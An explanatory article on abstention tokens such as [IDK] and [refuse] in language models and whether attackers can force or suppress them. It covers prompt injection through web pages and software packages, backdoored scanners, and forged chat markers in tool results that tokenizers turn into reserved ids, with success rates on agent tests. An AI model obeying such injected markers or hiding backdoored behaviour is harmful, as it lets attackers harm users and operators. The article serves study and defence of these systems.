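# Can attackers force or suppress a language model's abstention through special tokens?

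## What is an abstention token, and who might want to tamper with it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece; the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Chatbots work this way, and so do the agents that read email or search the web for someone. A model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, and just as fluently, so developers want it to decline when it has no good basis for an answer. Some developers have added an abstention token to the model's vocabulary, a dedicated symbol that they train it to produce in those cases. Published designs include [IDK], for "I don't know", and [refuse].

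An abstention token makes it easier for other software to detect that a model has declined to answer. When a model declines in ordinary sentences, the software has to recognise many different phrasings, often by matching key words, as the survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes. With a token, the software checks for one number. It can then hide the draft answer, run a web search or pass the question to a person. But relying on one number also makes the token an obvious target for tampering. Someone who could make the token appear at will could stop a system from answering questions it can answer, and someone who could suppress it could get answers from a system that should have abstained. Whether anyone can do either depends on how the token works and what the attacker can access.

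### From text to probabilities

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Most common English words take one token each, but other languages often need more. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. Every token in the vocabulary has a number, and a program called a tokenizer turns text into a list of these numbers, which the model receives as input.

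For each number the model looks up a vector, which is a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 values. Nobody writes these values by hand. During training the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each miss the training software slightly adjusts the vectors and the rest of the network's weights. Tokens that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. The network then combines the vectors for the whole text and produces a score $z_i$ for every entry $i$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns scores into probabilities:

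$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, a language model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". The software chooses one, often with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. It stops when the model produces a token that means "end of response".

That last token doesn't stand for a word. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, defines special tokens like this one as vocabulary entries that developers reserve for structural meaning. Each has its own number, called its reserved id. The number is arbitrary, and the token gets its meaning, such as "stop" or "I don't know", from training. Many models ship with unused special tokens, and a developer can give one of them a meaning through training.

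### How a conversation reaches the model

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chat assistant and has instructed it to answer from the leaflets in its database. A customer types, "Can I take this with my blood thinner?" The model receives the instruction and the question as a single sequence of tokens. The sequence starts with a special token that opens a message, followed by the word "system", the pharmacy's instruction, and a special token that closes the message. The customer's question is wrapped the same way, with the word "user" in place of "system". The sequence ends with another opening token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. If the leaflet doesn't mention blood thinners, a good reply is that the assistant does not know and that the customer should ask the pharmacist.

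The pattern of markers is called the chat template. It varies between models, even those built from the same base. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, warns that the wrong markers make a model perform drastically worse. For instance, without the final opening marker, a model may continue the customer's message instead of replying to it.

The markers indicate who is speaking, so only the template should be able to insert them. If a customer types the characters of a marker into the chat box, the tokenizer should break them into several ordinary tokens, so that the reserved id never appears inside a message. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) compares the flaw this rule guards against to a classic database attack in which typed data gets executed as a command. Software has to enforce the rule because the model receives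 only numbers. Two prompts can consist of identical characters and still differ in whether the markers carry their reserved ids, a difference that gives *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) its title.

The template puts these markers into the input, whereas the model is supposed to generate an abstention token itself. Each token the model generates then becomes part of the input for the next step. An attacker could therefore try to change either the score the model gives the abstention token or whether that token appears in the input.

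The system also has to decide when to act on the token. It can wait until the token is generated, or it can check the token's probability at each step and act once that passes a threshold. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, describe both options for a related token that marks harmful output. They set the threshold at 0.001 for two models and 0.01 for a third, so the flag takes effect long before it becomes the most likely next token. They also describe adding a fixed amount $b$ to the token's score, which multiplies its odds by $e^b$. With $b = 3$, a token at 1 per cent rises to about 17 per cent, and with $b = -3$ it falls to about 0.05 per cent. This lets an operator make a system more or less cautious without retraining it.

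### Not knowing and not being willing

The pharmacy assistant abstained, declining because the leaflet did not contain the answer. Jurafsky and Martin give an example of a safety refusal, from the data that developers use to teach safe behaviour. Someone asks how to obtain another person's social security number, and the model answers that doing so without consent is illegal and that it will not help. The model may well be able to produce the instructions, but it declines because of what they are for.

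Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*. They list missing evidence, false premises, underspecified problems and the limits of the model's knowledge as reasons for abstention. Wen and colleagues use the term more broadly, counting every refusal to answer as abstention, including refusals on grounds of harm. They model the decision with three scores between 0 and 1: whether the query $x$ is answerable, $a(x)$; how confident the model is in its response $y$, $c(x,y)$; and how well the query and response fit human values, $h(x,y)$. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers without reservation only if all three are 1. For all other cases, the designer chooses a rule for combining the scores.

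Their broad definition suits a survey, but the narrower one is more useful for studying tampering, because an attacker who wants a bomb recipe has a different goal from one who wants a patient misled about a dose. The phrase "abstention token" still covers both kinds of declining, since designers have built such tokens for each. Under the three-score scheme, an attacker can force a complete abstention by driving a single score to zero, but removing all hesitation requires all three scores to equal one. Wen and colleagues call their workflow idealised, and a real model may not compute such scores separately, so this is at most a reason to suspect that forcing abstention is easier than suppressing it.

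A model that declines more often is not automatically safer, either. Another of the textbook's examples shows how developers train models on human preferences, using a question about what malaria is. The rejected reply is "I don't know what malaria is," and the preferred one quotes a public health agency's definition.

### Who could interfere, and what they would gain

Forced abstention means making a model decline a request that it would otherwise have answered. Suppressed abstention means making it answer when it would otherwise have declined or signalled doubt. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers on generative AI by what they control: the documents a model will read, the queries it receives, its training data, or its parameters. A slightly different division works better for abstention tokens, and it includes the operator who runs the system, whom NIST leaves out.

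Most people can only supply text, by writing a web page that an assistant looks up, sending an email that an agent sorts, or typing into the chat box. That can be enough to tamper with a language model, because it receives instructions and data through the same channel, and text that should count as data can work as an instruction (a prompt injection). Suppose a company has a model inspect software packages before anyone installs them, and the author of a malicious package includes text that makes the model decline to scan it. If the staff treat the declined scan as a glitch and install the package anyway, the author gains access to the company's systems and its customers are harmed. A saboteur might also put similar text into a shared document to stall the payment workflow that reads it, which would delay everyone's payments. Other attackers might want to suppress abstention. The seller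 of a food supplement, for example, might write a page that leads a health assistant to drop its warning about thin evidence and name a dose, so that a patient buys the supplement because of a confident wrong answer.

An ordinary user is also in this position, but with different motives. Many users would like their assistant to stop refusing harmful requests, while few gain by making it decline. If it complies, the people harmed are usually outside the conversation.

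Programming interfaces may let some users change how random the choice of tokens is, add a bias to chosen tokens, or see token probabilities. Hugging Face's guide also documents prefilling, in which the user writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Programmers use it for harmless purposes such as keeping replies in a fixed data format. Unless the provider withholds these controls for special tokens, they can directly change the quantity that is compared with a threshold. Xhonneux and colleagues assume a provider that filters special tokens out of what users receive. The motives for tampering can be petty. A clerk who runs the expenses checker might want it to abstain on his own claims if they then go to a colleague who approves everything at the employer's expense. An analyst who needs a figure in every row of a table might switch off the model's way of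 leaving a row blank, which would leave whoever relies on the table with some invented numbers.

An attacker with access to training data or weights can change the model itself, and this access is easier to get than it may sound. NIST points out that published training sets are often lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains behind them and replace the content. Others can alter a model through a public fine-tuning service, or download an open model, change it and republish it. An attacker who wants to force abstention could build a backdoor into a malware scanner, so that it behaves normally in every test and declines only when a file carries the attacker's own mark. The attacker could then keep exploiting this blind spot in every organisation that adopts the scanner. An attacker who wants to suppress abstention could publish a model that never abstains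 and looks impressive in a demonstration. This could bring the publisher more downloads, but a clinic that builds on the model could give patients answers when the original model would have abstained.

Someone who runs a private copy of a model hardly needs an attack to suppress the token. Xhonneux and colleagues say their red flag token does not cover this case, because harmful text is just as usable with a flag in it as without. A token protects people only where software outside the attacker's control reads it and acts on it.

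Finally, the operator can tamper with abstention without any trick, because it chooses the threshold, writes the system's instructions and decides what the customer sees. NIST's account of misuse concerns people who get around restrictions that a system's owner has imposed, so it treats the owner as the party to protect. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an owner who misuses abstention, a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a long review with burdensome requirements, until many give up. The lender gets the customers it wants, and regulators see fewer outright rejections. The paper is about classifiers, models that sort cases into categories and abstain when their confidence is low, but a firm would have the same motive to have its chat assistant say it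 "cannot determine" whether some callers qualify. Those callers would have no refusal to appeal against. The opposite motive is probably more common, since an assistant that always answers may sell better than one that often admits ignorance. A company could raise the threshold for abstaining on its medical assistant, so that it abstains less often and gives users wrong answers instead.

Evidence about one of these positions does not necessarily apply to another. If researchers edit a model's weights and it starts declining everything, they have shown that the behaviour is possible, but not that an email could cause it. If typed text fails to affect an abstention token, a user with a bias control might still be able to. Defences are also specific to a position. A tokenizer that breaks typed markers into ordinary text prevents people who can only supply text from inserting the token by typing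 it, but does not stop a lender from setting its own threshold.

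## How does a model learn to say "I don't know" or "I refuse" with a token?

Ordinary chat models decline in many different words. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) put 1,000 unanswerable questions to ten models and recorded the first token of each reply that fitted a standard pattern of declining. The final list has 17 tokens, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Beyond". Several of these could also begin an answer. Two human annotators who sorted the openings disagreed on 2.4 per cent of them, mostly because a reply started with an answer and then switched to declining.

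A special token removes this guesswork if training puts it only in abstentions. Two designs from December 2024 started this line of work, one for questions a model can't answer and one for requests it should refuse.

### Moving probability onto [IDK]

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add one token to an existing model's vocabulary, give it a random vector, and continue the model's original training on ordinary text. This requires no labels marking questions as answerable or unanswerable, because the text itself shows which token comes next.

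In normal training, the target puts all its weight on that right token. The software adjusts the model to reduce a loss of $-\log p_{\text{right}}$, which is small when the model gave the right token a high probability. [IDK]-tuning moves part of the target, a share called $\lambda$, to the new token:

$$L = -(1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{right}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{IDK}}$$

The size of the share depends on how badly the right token lost to the model's favourite:

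$$\lambda = \Pi \left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{favourite}}}\right), \qquad \Pi = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose a training sentence names the province in which a village lies. The model gives the right name a probability of 0.1 and the most probable token, a wrong name, 0.4. The ratio is 0.25, so $\lambda$ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The target is now 0.625 for the right name, 0.375 for [IDK] and zero for everything else. If $\lambda$ stays fixed during the update, each token's score moves in proportion to the gap between its target and its current probability. The scores of the right name and [IDK] rise, and the score of the wrong name falls. The update therefore teaches the model a little of the fact, but also makes it slightly more likely to produce [IDK] on similar sentences. When the right token is already the most probable, $\lambda$ is zero and the target is the usual one.

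Cohen and colleagues call $\lambda$ the uncertainty factor, but the name is slightly misleading because $\lambda$ marks error. A model that gives a probability of 0.98 to a wrong name and 0.001 to the right one gets almost the largest possible factor, even though it was confident. In use, the model has no right answer to compare its prediction with, so it has to estimate from the context whether it is about to make a mistake. This matters for tampering because an outsider may have written part of that context.

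The constant $\Pi$ caps $\lambda$ at one half, so that [IDK] is never a better prediction than the right token. The model can still learn to prefer [IDK] over many examples. In sentences about obscure villages, the right token's share of the target goes to a different name each time, while [IDK] gets a share every time. If the model can't tell the villages apart, it ends up giving [IDK] a higher probability than any single name.

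A separate penalty discourages false [IDK]s. When the model's top prediction is correct, training adds $-\log(1-p_{\text{IDK}})$ to the loss, where $p_{\text{IDK}}$ is the probability of [IDK]. The penalty is about 0.05 when that probability is 0.05, 0.69 at 0.5, and 2.3 at 0.9.

Cohen and colleagues found that without the cap and the penalty, training collapses and the model puts most of its probability on [IDK] whatever the text. One likely reason is that the "favourite" in the formula can be [IDK] itself. Once it is, even the model's best real answer counts as a miss, and the next update shifts more weight to [IDK]. The safeguards were enough for most models but not for the two smallest, with 70 million and 160 million parameters. Their starting probability for [IDK] was so low that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss explode. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter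 model got none of its predictions right, and neither model fully recovered.

### What the token gained and what it cost

The largest model Cohen and colleagues tested was Mistral-7B, which they trained on a further billion tokens of text. They gave it factual sentences to complete, some of them made from questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and PopQA, a set of questions about individual facts. They measured precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, and recall, the share of all questions the model got right. On TriviaQA, precision rose from 52.0 to 72.5 per cent while recall stayed at 52.0. On PopQA, precision rose from 35.5 to 78.1 per cent, but recall fell from 35.5 to 20.5.

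Working back from the two measures gives the outcome for every hundred questions:

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | [IDK] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | original | 52.0 | 48.0 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | [IDK]-tuned | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| PopQA | original | 35.5 | 64.5 | 0 |
| PopQA | [IDK]-tuned | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

On TriviaQA, the token removed more than half of the errors without reducing the number of right answers. On PopQA, it removed nine in ten errors, but the model also lost 15 right answers per hundred and abstained on about three-quarters of the questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person who asked.

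Much of the gain is possible without a special token. Semantic entropy, one of the methods in the comparison, samples several answers from the unmodified model and abstains unless more than half of them agree in meaning. It reached 68.5 per cent precision on TriviaQA with slightly better recall, and 68.7 per cent on PopQA with about the same recall. The token did somewhat better and needs only one answer per question.

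The model also sometimes abstains without using the token. When Cohen and colleagues read 200 of the tuned Mistral's failures by hand, 16 per cent were abstentions in words such as "unknown" or "mystery". Software that checks only for the reserved id would treat these as answers. In long texts, [IDK] is likely to come up somewhere, so the researchers ignored the token in their summarisation tests. The summaries were nearly as good as the original model's, but they carried no signal of the model's uncertainty.

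Later methods use the token's probability even when the model doesn't output the token. *PRISM* (2026) describes one of them, SEAL, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025. SEAL trains a [REJ] token in a similar way, reads its probability at every step, and penalises continuations that look risky. The probability of [REJ] can therefore change the reply even if the token never appears in it.

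### Opening a reply with [refuse]

Developers add refusal tokens at a later stage, when they train a model on example conversations. They put [refuse] before every example reply that declines and [respond] before every one that answers. The model learns to predict which token suits a request and to write a reply that matches whichever token is there. Software can therefore read the probability of [refuse] before the model has written a word. If the software inserts [refuse] itself, the model will usually refuse.

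Suppose a website for science teachers and a homework helper for young children use the same model, and someone on each asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The model gives [refuse] a probability of 0.3 in both cases. The teachers' site answers because its threshold is 0.5, while the homework helper declines because its threshold is 0.2.

A single threshold governs every kind of refusal, but category tokens allow a separate threshold for each kind. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of Llama 3 8B in which each type of refusal, such as violence, illegal activity or self-harm, has its own token. A news archive could raise the threshold for violence so that reporters can ask about wars, and keep the one for self-harm low.

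The training data include CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline, together with similar-looking ones that it should answer. The requests it should answer matter because a model that refused everything would do perfectly on the others.

Training makes a refusal likely after the [refuse] token but doesn't guarantee one, because no rule in the software prevents the model from producing the token and then answering anyway. A log that counts tokens would then record a refusal even though the user received an answer. An operator who needs certainty has to discard the model's reply whenever the token appears and send a fixed message instead.

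Alagharu and colleagues also found that training with category tokens creates a separate direction for each category in the lists of numbers that pass between the network's layers. By pushing those numbers along or against a direction while the model ran, they made it refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. But anyone who runs their own copy could push the other way without involving the token or its threshold, so protecting only the reserved id wouldn't prevent this.

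### Putting the doubt after the answer

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) moves the token to the end of the answer. To estimate how well a model knows each training question, the method asks the model the question five times, each time after three different worked examples, and has another language model mark the answers. The share of right answers is the knowledge score. If the score is zero, the training example is the right answer followed by an I-don't-know token. Otherwise, it is the right answer alone.

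The score also sets how much each example counts in training. With five samples, the weight is

$$w = \frac{5 \times \text{score} + 1}{6}$$

so a question that the model always gets right counts six times as much as one that it always gets wrong. This keeps the training from drilling unfamiliar facts into the model, which earlier research had linked to false answers. For Llama 3.2-3B, the small model in the main experiments, 67 per cent of the medical exam questions in MedQA had a score of zero, against 14 per cent of the science questions in SciQ.

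The study compared placing the token after the answer, before the answer, and in place of the answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answered correctly, whether or not it flagged the answer. "False flags" is the share of right answers that carried the token. HaluEval is a set of general questions on which models often invent facts.

| Placement | HaluEval: accuracy / false flags | MedQA: accuracy / false flags | SciQ: accuracy / false flags |
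|---|---|---|---|
| After the answer | 29.8 / 11.4 | 18.5 / 21.6 | 62.6 / 3.7 |
| Before the answer | 29.7 / 26.8 | 16.3 / 45.2 | 62.8 / 15.6 |
| In place of the answer | 21.2 / none possible | 7.5 / none possible | 52.7 / none possible |

Moving the token from the start to the end cut false flags by more than half on all three tests and left accuracy about the same or better. According to the paper, a model that opens with the token commits to it before working anything out, whereas a token at the end can draw on the finished answer. The last row looks worse partly because a reply that consists only of the token can't be scored as correct.

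The method works less well on questions from outside its training data. On SelfAware, a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the model flagged 42 per cent of the answerable ones and only 16 per cent of the unanswerable ones. A 3-billion-parameter model can't correctly answer many answerable questions, so some of those flags were reasonable. But the token evidently identifies gaps in the model's factual knowledge much better than it identifies questions nobody could answer.

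Text in the prompt can affect the model's use of the token, even if the person who wrote it has no access to the model itself. An experiment designed for another purpose showed this. When the prompt included a paragraph of relevant knowledge, false flags on HaluEval fell from 11.4 to 3.5 per cent, and the model's use of the token changed sharply. A good system should respond this way, since the paragraph often contained the answer. The paragraphs were all genuine, however, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would react to a misleading one.

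### Leaving the decision outside the model

A model may not need to learn abstention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a method called TAPS in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They train a model only to answer correctly. A separate program then scores each finished answer for confidence and withholds those below a threshold.

To compare it fairly with abstention training, they hold the share of questions answered, $c$, constant. A model that answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right may only be more selective than one that answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent right. At a fixed $c$, the error rate among the answers, $r$, splits into parts:

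$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate when it answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A system that withholds 25 answers, 20 of them wrong, has $c = 0.75$ and $G_{\text{dis}} = 0.8$. It leaves 20 errors among 75 answers, or 27 per cent. If training also corrects five of those errors, 15 remain, or 20 per cent. The drop from 27 to 20 per cent comes from better answering, but an observer who saw only the error rates might attribute it to better abstention.

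This is largely what Zhang and colleagues found in TruthRL, a method that rewards a model with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The starting model would have got 84.3 per cent of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong. When semantic entropy was used to decide when the starting model should abstain, with no training, the equivalent figure was 84.6 per cent. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

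TAPS, using a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity to score confidence, had a lower average error rate than all three abstention-trained methods in the comparison, by 1.5 percentage points against TruthRL and by 8.1 and 9.4 points against the other two. The small lead over TruthRL came from one reasoning model, and TAPS did slightly worse than TruthRL on average on the other two models. There is stronger evidence that TAPS gives more control over how often a model answers. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed the share of questions answered by less than five points in eight of nine settings, while a TAPS operator can choose any share by moving the threshold. Zhang and colleagues did not test [IDK]-tuning or refusal tokens, so their results don't show how those designs compare.

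TAPS has no abstention token for an attacker to insert or block, but its confidence score still depends on how the model processes text that an attacker may have written. Training for accuracy also weakened some of the model's own confidence signals. The classifier degraded less because the researchers refitted it after training.

### Design choices that matter for security

If the abstention token comes at the start of a reply, an attacker can influence that one early choice, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from it. The operator can also act on the token before the user sees anything. If the token comes at the end, the model has already written the full answer. An application that displays words as the model produces them has shown the user that answer by then, and a reply that reaches its length limit never includes the token. An attacker who suppresses a token at the end can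 make a wrong answer look confident, while forcing one there only adds doubt to a right answer, unless the software hides every flagged reply.

If a system waits for the model to generate [refuse], its decision depends partly on chance. When [refuse] has a probability of 0.9 and the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, one attempt in ten opens with [respond] on average. Someone who sends the same request ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one such opening. A system that instead refuses whenever the probability of [refuse] is above 0.5 declines every time.

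The threshold determines which kind of tampering is easier. To push a harmless request from a probability of 0.01 over a threshold of 0.5, an attacker must raise the token's score by 4.6, which multiplies its odds by about 100. A threshold of 0.2 requires an increase of only 3.2. To pull a request from 0.9 to below the threshold, the attacker must lower the score by 2.2 if the threshold is 0.5, or by 3.6 if it is 0.2. A cautious operator who lowers the threshold therefore makes abstention harder to suppress but easier to force, and no threshold is safer than another against both.

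Who can change the setting also matters. An operator can keep the threshold in its own software, where nothing a user types can change it, but the operator can still abuse it. *What Models Know* lets users allow or suppress the token when they run the model. Suppressing it suits someone who wants a plain question-answering system, but it also removes the warning for anyone who later relies on the answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) puts the threshold in the prompt. The model is given a number in the system message and instructed to answer only if its chance of being right is higher, and otherwise to return "IDK" as ordinary text. A developer can try this on an existing chat model without adding a token. But the model then receives the threshold through the same channel as the user's question, and the model has to apply it rather than the surrounding software.

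Cohen and colleagues, *What Models Know* and Zhang and colleagues all tested their methods on questions that weren't designed to manipulate the score. Their results give a baseline but don't measure how well the methods would resist an attack. The same design questions come up for special tokens that act later in a reply, such as the red flag token or [RESET], which makes a model discard an unsafe beginning and start again.

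### Do widely used models have such tokens?

No documented case of a widely deployed model with an abstention token has turned up, though the large providers do let software detect refusals. OpenAI's programming guide *Structured Outputs* lists "programmatically detectable" safety refusals among the feature's benefits, but doesn't mention a vocabulary entry behind the signal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells programmers to check for a stop reason called "refusal", a label that the interface returns with the reply. According to the guide, this happens when classifiers that monitor the reply as it streams intervene over a possible policy violation, so the signal doesn't rely on an abstention token.

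A refusal signal affects the software around it even when it isn't a visible token. In the 2025 version of its guide, Anthropic tells programmers to remove or change the refused turn before continuing, or the model will keep refusing. An application that doesn't do this could stay blocked after a single refusal.

Models with public weights are easier to inspect. OpenAI has published the conversation format of gpt-oss, its open-weight model family. The special tokens in the published examples mark where messages begin and end and who is speaking. None of them stands for "I don't know" or "I refuse", though the examples don't cover the full vocabulary.

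The models confirmed to use "I don't know" or refusal tokens are research models. Cohen and colleagues released their [IDK]-tuned models, and the Llama 3 8B version with category refusal tokens can be downloaded, so researchers can test attacks on both without access to a commercial system.

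## Can typed text reach the model as a real control token?

When someone types "[refuse]" into a chat box, the tokenizer may convert it to the special token's reserved id or split it into ordinary tokens for the brackets and the word. With default settings, the tokenizers of many open models convert a special token's text to its reserved id, even if the text comes from a stranger's web page that an assistant looked up. The operator can prevent this because tokenization happens on the operator's server.

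### One string, two encodings

A typical tokenizer starts with single bytes and keeps joining neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of pairs. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a written guide based on a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, explains the procedure. GPT-2's tokenizer first cuts the text wherever letters meet digits or punctuation, and never joins pieces across a cut. Many chat markers are a word between brackets and vertical bars, so this procedure would turn them into several ordinary tokens.

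Special tokens bypass ordinary tokenization. The tokenizer searches the text for the exact characters of each special token and replaces them with that token's reserved id. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, tests this with the marker that opens the assistant's turn in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The tokenizer converts the marker to the single id 32001 when the search is on and to six ordinary tokens when it is off.

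The tokenizer searches for markers because the template usually combines them with the messages in one long string of plain characters. It has to turn the template's markers into reserved ids, which the model uses to locate the start of each message. But it converts the whole string at once, so it can't distinguish a marker that the template inserted from an identical one that a customer typed. To keep them apart, the server has to tokenize the customer's text separately, with the search off, and then join the lists of ids.

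People who send text can't choose how it is encoded, since they supply only characters. The operator can, but may not notice which encoding is in use, because the request and the log show the same string either way. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* tested vLLM, a common program for running open models, by putting six different markers into user messages and tool results. All six reached the model as reserved ids. Outsiders can't see the ids in commercial services that accept only text.

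The list that pairs strings with numbers is stored in a file. NVIDIA warns that an attacker who can edit this file can map any string to any number, but editing the file takes far more access than typing into a chat box.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In an early public warning in August 2024, Karpathy wrote that searching input for special tokens looks convenient but can create security holes "equivalent to SQL injection attacks". SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name and make the database run it. A tokenizer that searches a customer's message for special tokens has a similar flaw, because it lets the customer's text act as control tokens. The problem was easy to miss, and Willison, a programmer who passed the warning on, admitted that the topic had confused him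 for most of a year.

The database comparison fits the tokenizer better than the model. A database executes a valid command exactly as written, whereas a language model only assigns probabilities to the next token. A reserved id in the wrong place may therefore change the model's behaviour a lot, a little or not at all. Most attack studies changed the markers' visible text along with their ids, so their results don't show how much the ids themselves contributed.

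### What the reserved id adds to an attack

Zhan and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed only the token ids. They started from a known prompt injection, in which the attacker surrounds an instruction in a tool's result with imitation chat markers so that it looks like a new message. Chang and colleagues had earlier found that this raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a test for agents, from 5.18 to 32.05 per cent.

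For each test case, Zhan and colleagues built two prompts from identical characters. In one, the forged markers kept their reserved ids. In the other, they became ordinary tokens. This alone would not have been a fair comparison, because ordinary encoding adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and an unusual sequence of tokens can affect a model by itself. They therefore built a control prompt with the reserved ids intact, in which they broke up ordinary words elsewhere until the number of tokens matched. The effect of the reserved ids is

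$$\Delta = \text{success rate of the control} - \text{success rate with ordinary encoding}$$

Their main test was InjecAgent, which presents a model with a user's task and a tool result that contains the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the model next calls the tool that the attacker named. In "direct harm" cases that tool does something damaging, and in "data stealing" cases the attacker wants the user's data. Each row below covers 400 cases, and the "plain words" column shows results for the same attack with role labels in plain words instead of markers. Figures are success rates in per cent, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

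| Model | Attack | Plain words | Ordinary encoding | Control | Reserved ids | Gap $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
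| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

On Llama-3.1, the control attack succeeded in about 391 of the 400 direct-harm cases. A version with the same characters and number of tokens, but without the reserved ids, succeeded in about 159. The gap was between 39 and 66 percentage points on three of the four model families. The extra tokens made almost no difference, since the control attack's success rate stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original attack's in every row.

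Zhan and colleagues ran each comparison three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. Seven of the eight gaps passed, all except data stealing on Qwen3-8B. They also moved the extra tokens next to the forged markers, in case a disturbance at that spot explained the result. On Llama-3.1, placing them just after a marker reduced the direct-harm gap to 44 points. Placement made little difference on the other models.

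### Why Qwen3-8B was different

On Qwen3-8B, most of the attack's effect came from the visible text of the markers. With ordinary encoding, the attack still scored 55 points higher on direct harm than the plain-words version. Capitalising the first letter of each marker lowered the attack's score by 39 points on Qwen3-8B, but changed it by less than 10 on the other models.

The model's reasoning seems to explain this. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts, unless an operator switches this off. When Zhan and colleagues switched it off, the direct-harm gap grew from 8 to 50 points. Success with ordinary encoding fell from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent, while success with reserved ids rose slightly. Without the ids, the model apparently had to work out from the text that a new message had begun, and reasoning let it do so. It needed no reasoning to follow the attacker's instruction when the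 ids were present. The gap for the larger Qwen3-32B grew less, from 18 points with reasoning to 35 without.

The 8-point figure also depends on the attacker's text. With two other versions of the forged block, the gap was 0 and 19 points on Qwen3-8B, and 55 and 62 points on Llama-3.1. An operator running Qwen3-8B therefore can't assume that ordinary encoding always does little or that it always helps.

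### How a marker gets its influence

A reserved id can affect the model only through the vector the model looks up for it. Zhan and colleagues kept the reserved ids but replaced each marker's vector with the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces. On Llama-3.1, this reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2 to 58.4 per cent. When they used a different control token's vector instead, the rate was 96.1 per cent. The attack evidently did not require the marker's own vector, but it worked much less well with an average of ordinary vectors.

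Conversation training seems to give these vectors much of their influence. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their conversation-trained versions. They measured how much the reserved ids changed the score of the attacker's tool relative to the user's tool. In the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the change was 0.15, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. In the trained version, it was 7.82, which multiplies them by about 2,500. The other two pairs shifted in the same direction, but by much less. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the change rose from −0.46 to 0.68.

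Zhan and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to treat the markers' vectors as proof of a boundary, because during this training the markers appear only where a message really begins or ends. The model would then treat a forged marker with the same vector as a boundary too.

### Complete tasks instead of single steps

InjecAgent checks only the model's next step, and a model that calls the wrong tool might still do no damage. AgentDojo is stricter because it has the agent work through a whole task, for instance in simulated banking or travel software, and counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's goal has been achieved by the end.

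The gap was smaller there, at 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B across 409 pairs of user tasks and attacks. A second set of tasks added Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B. The gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and setting, and statistically significant in every run for six of them. In the banking tasks, attacks on Llama-3.1 succeeded 19.1 per cent of the time in the control and 6.7 per cent with ordinary encoding, a reduction of about two in three successful attacks.

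### Why an earlier experiment found no effect

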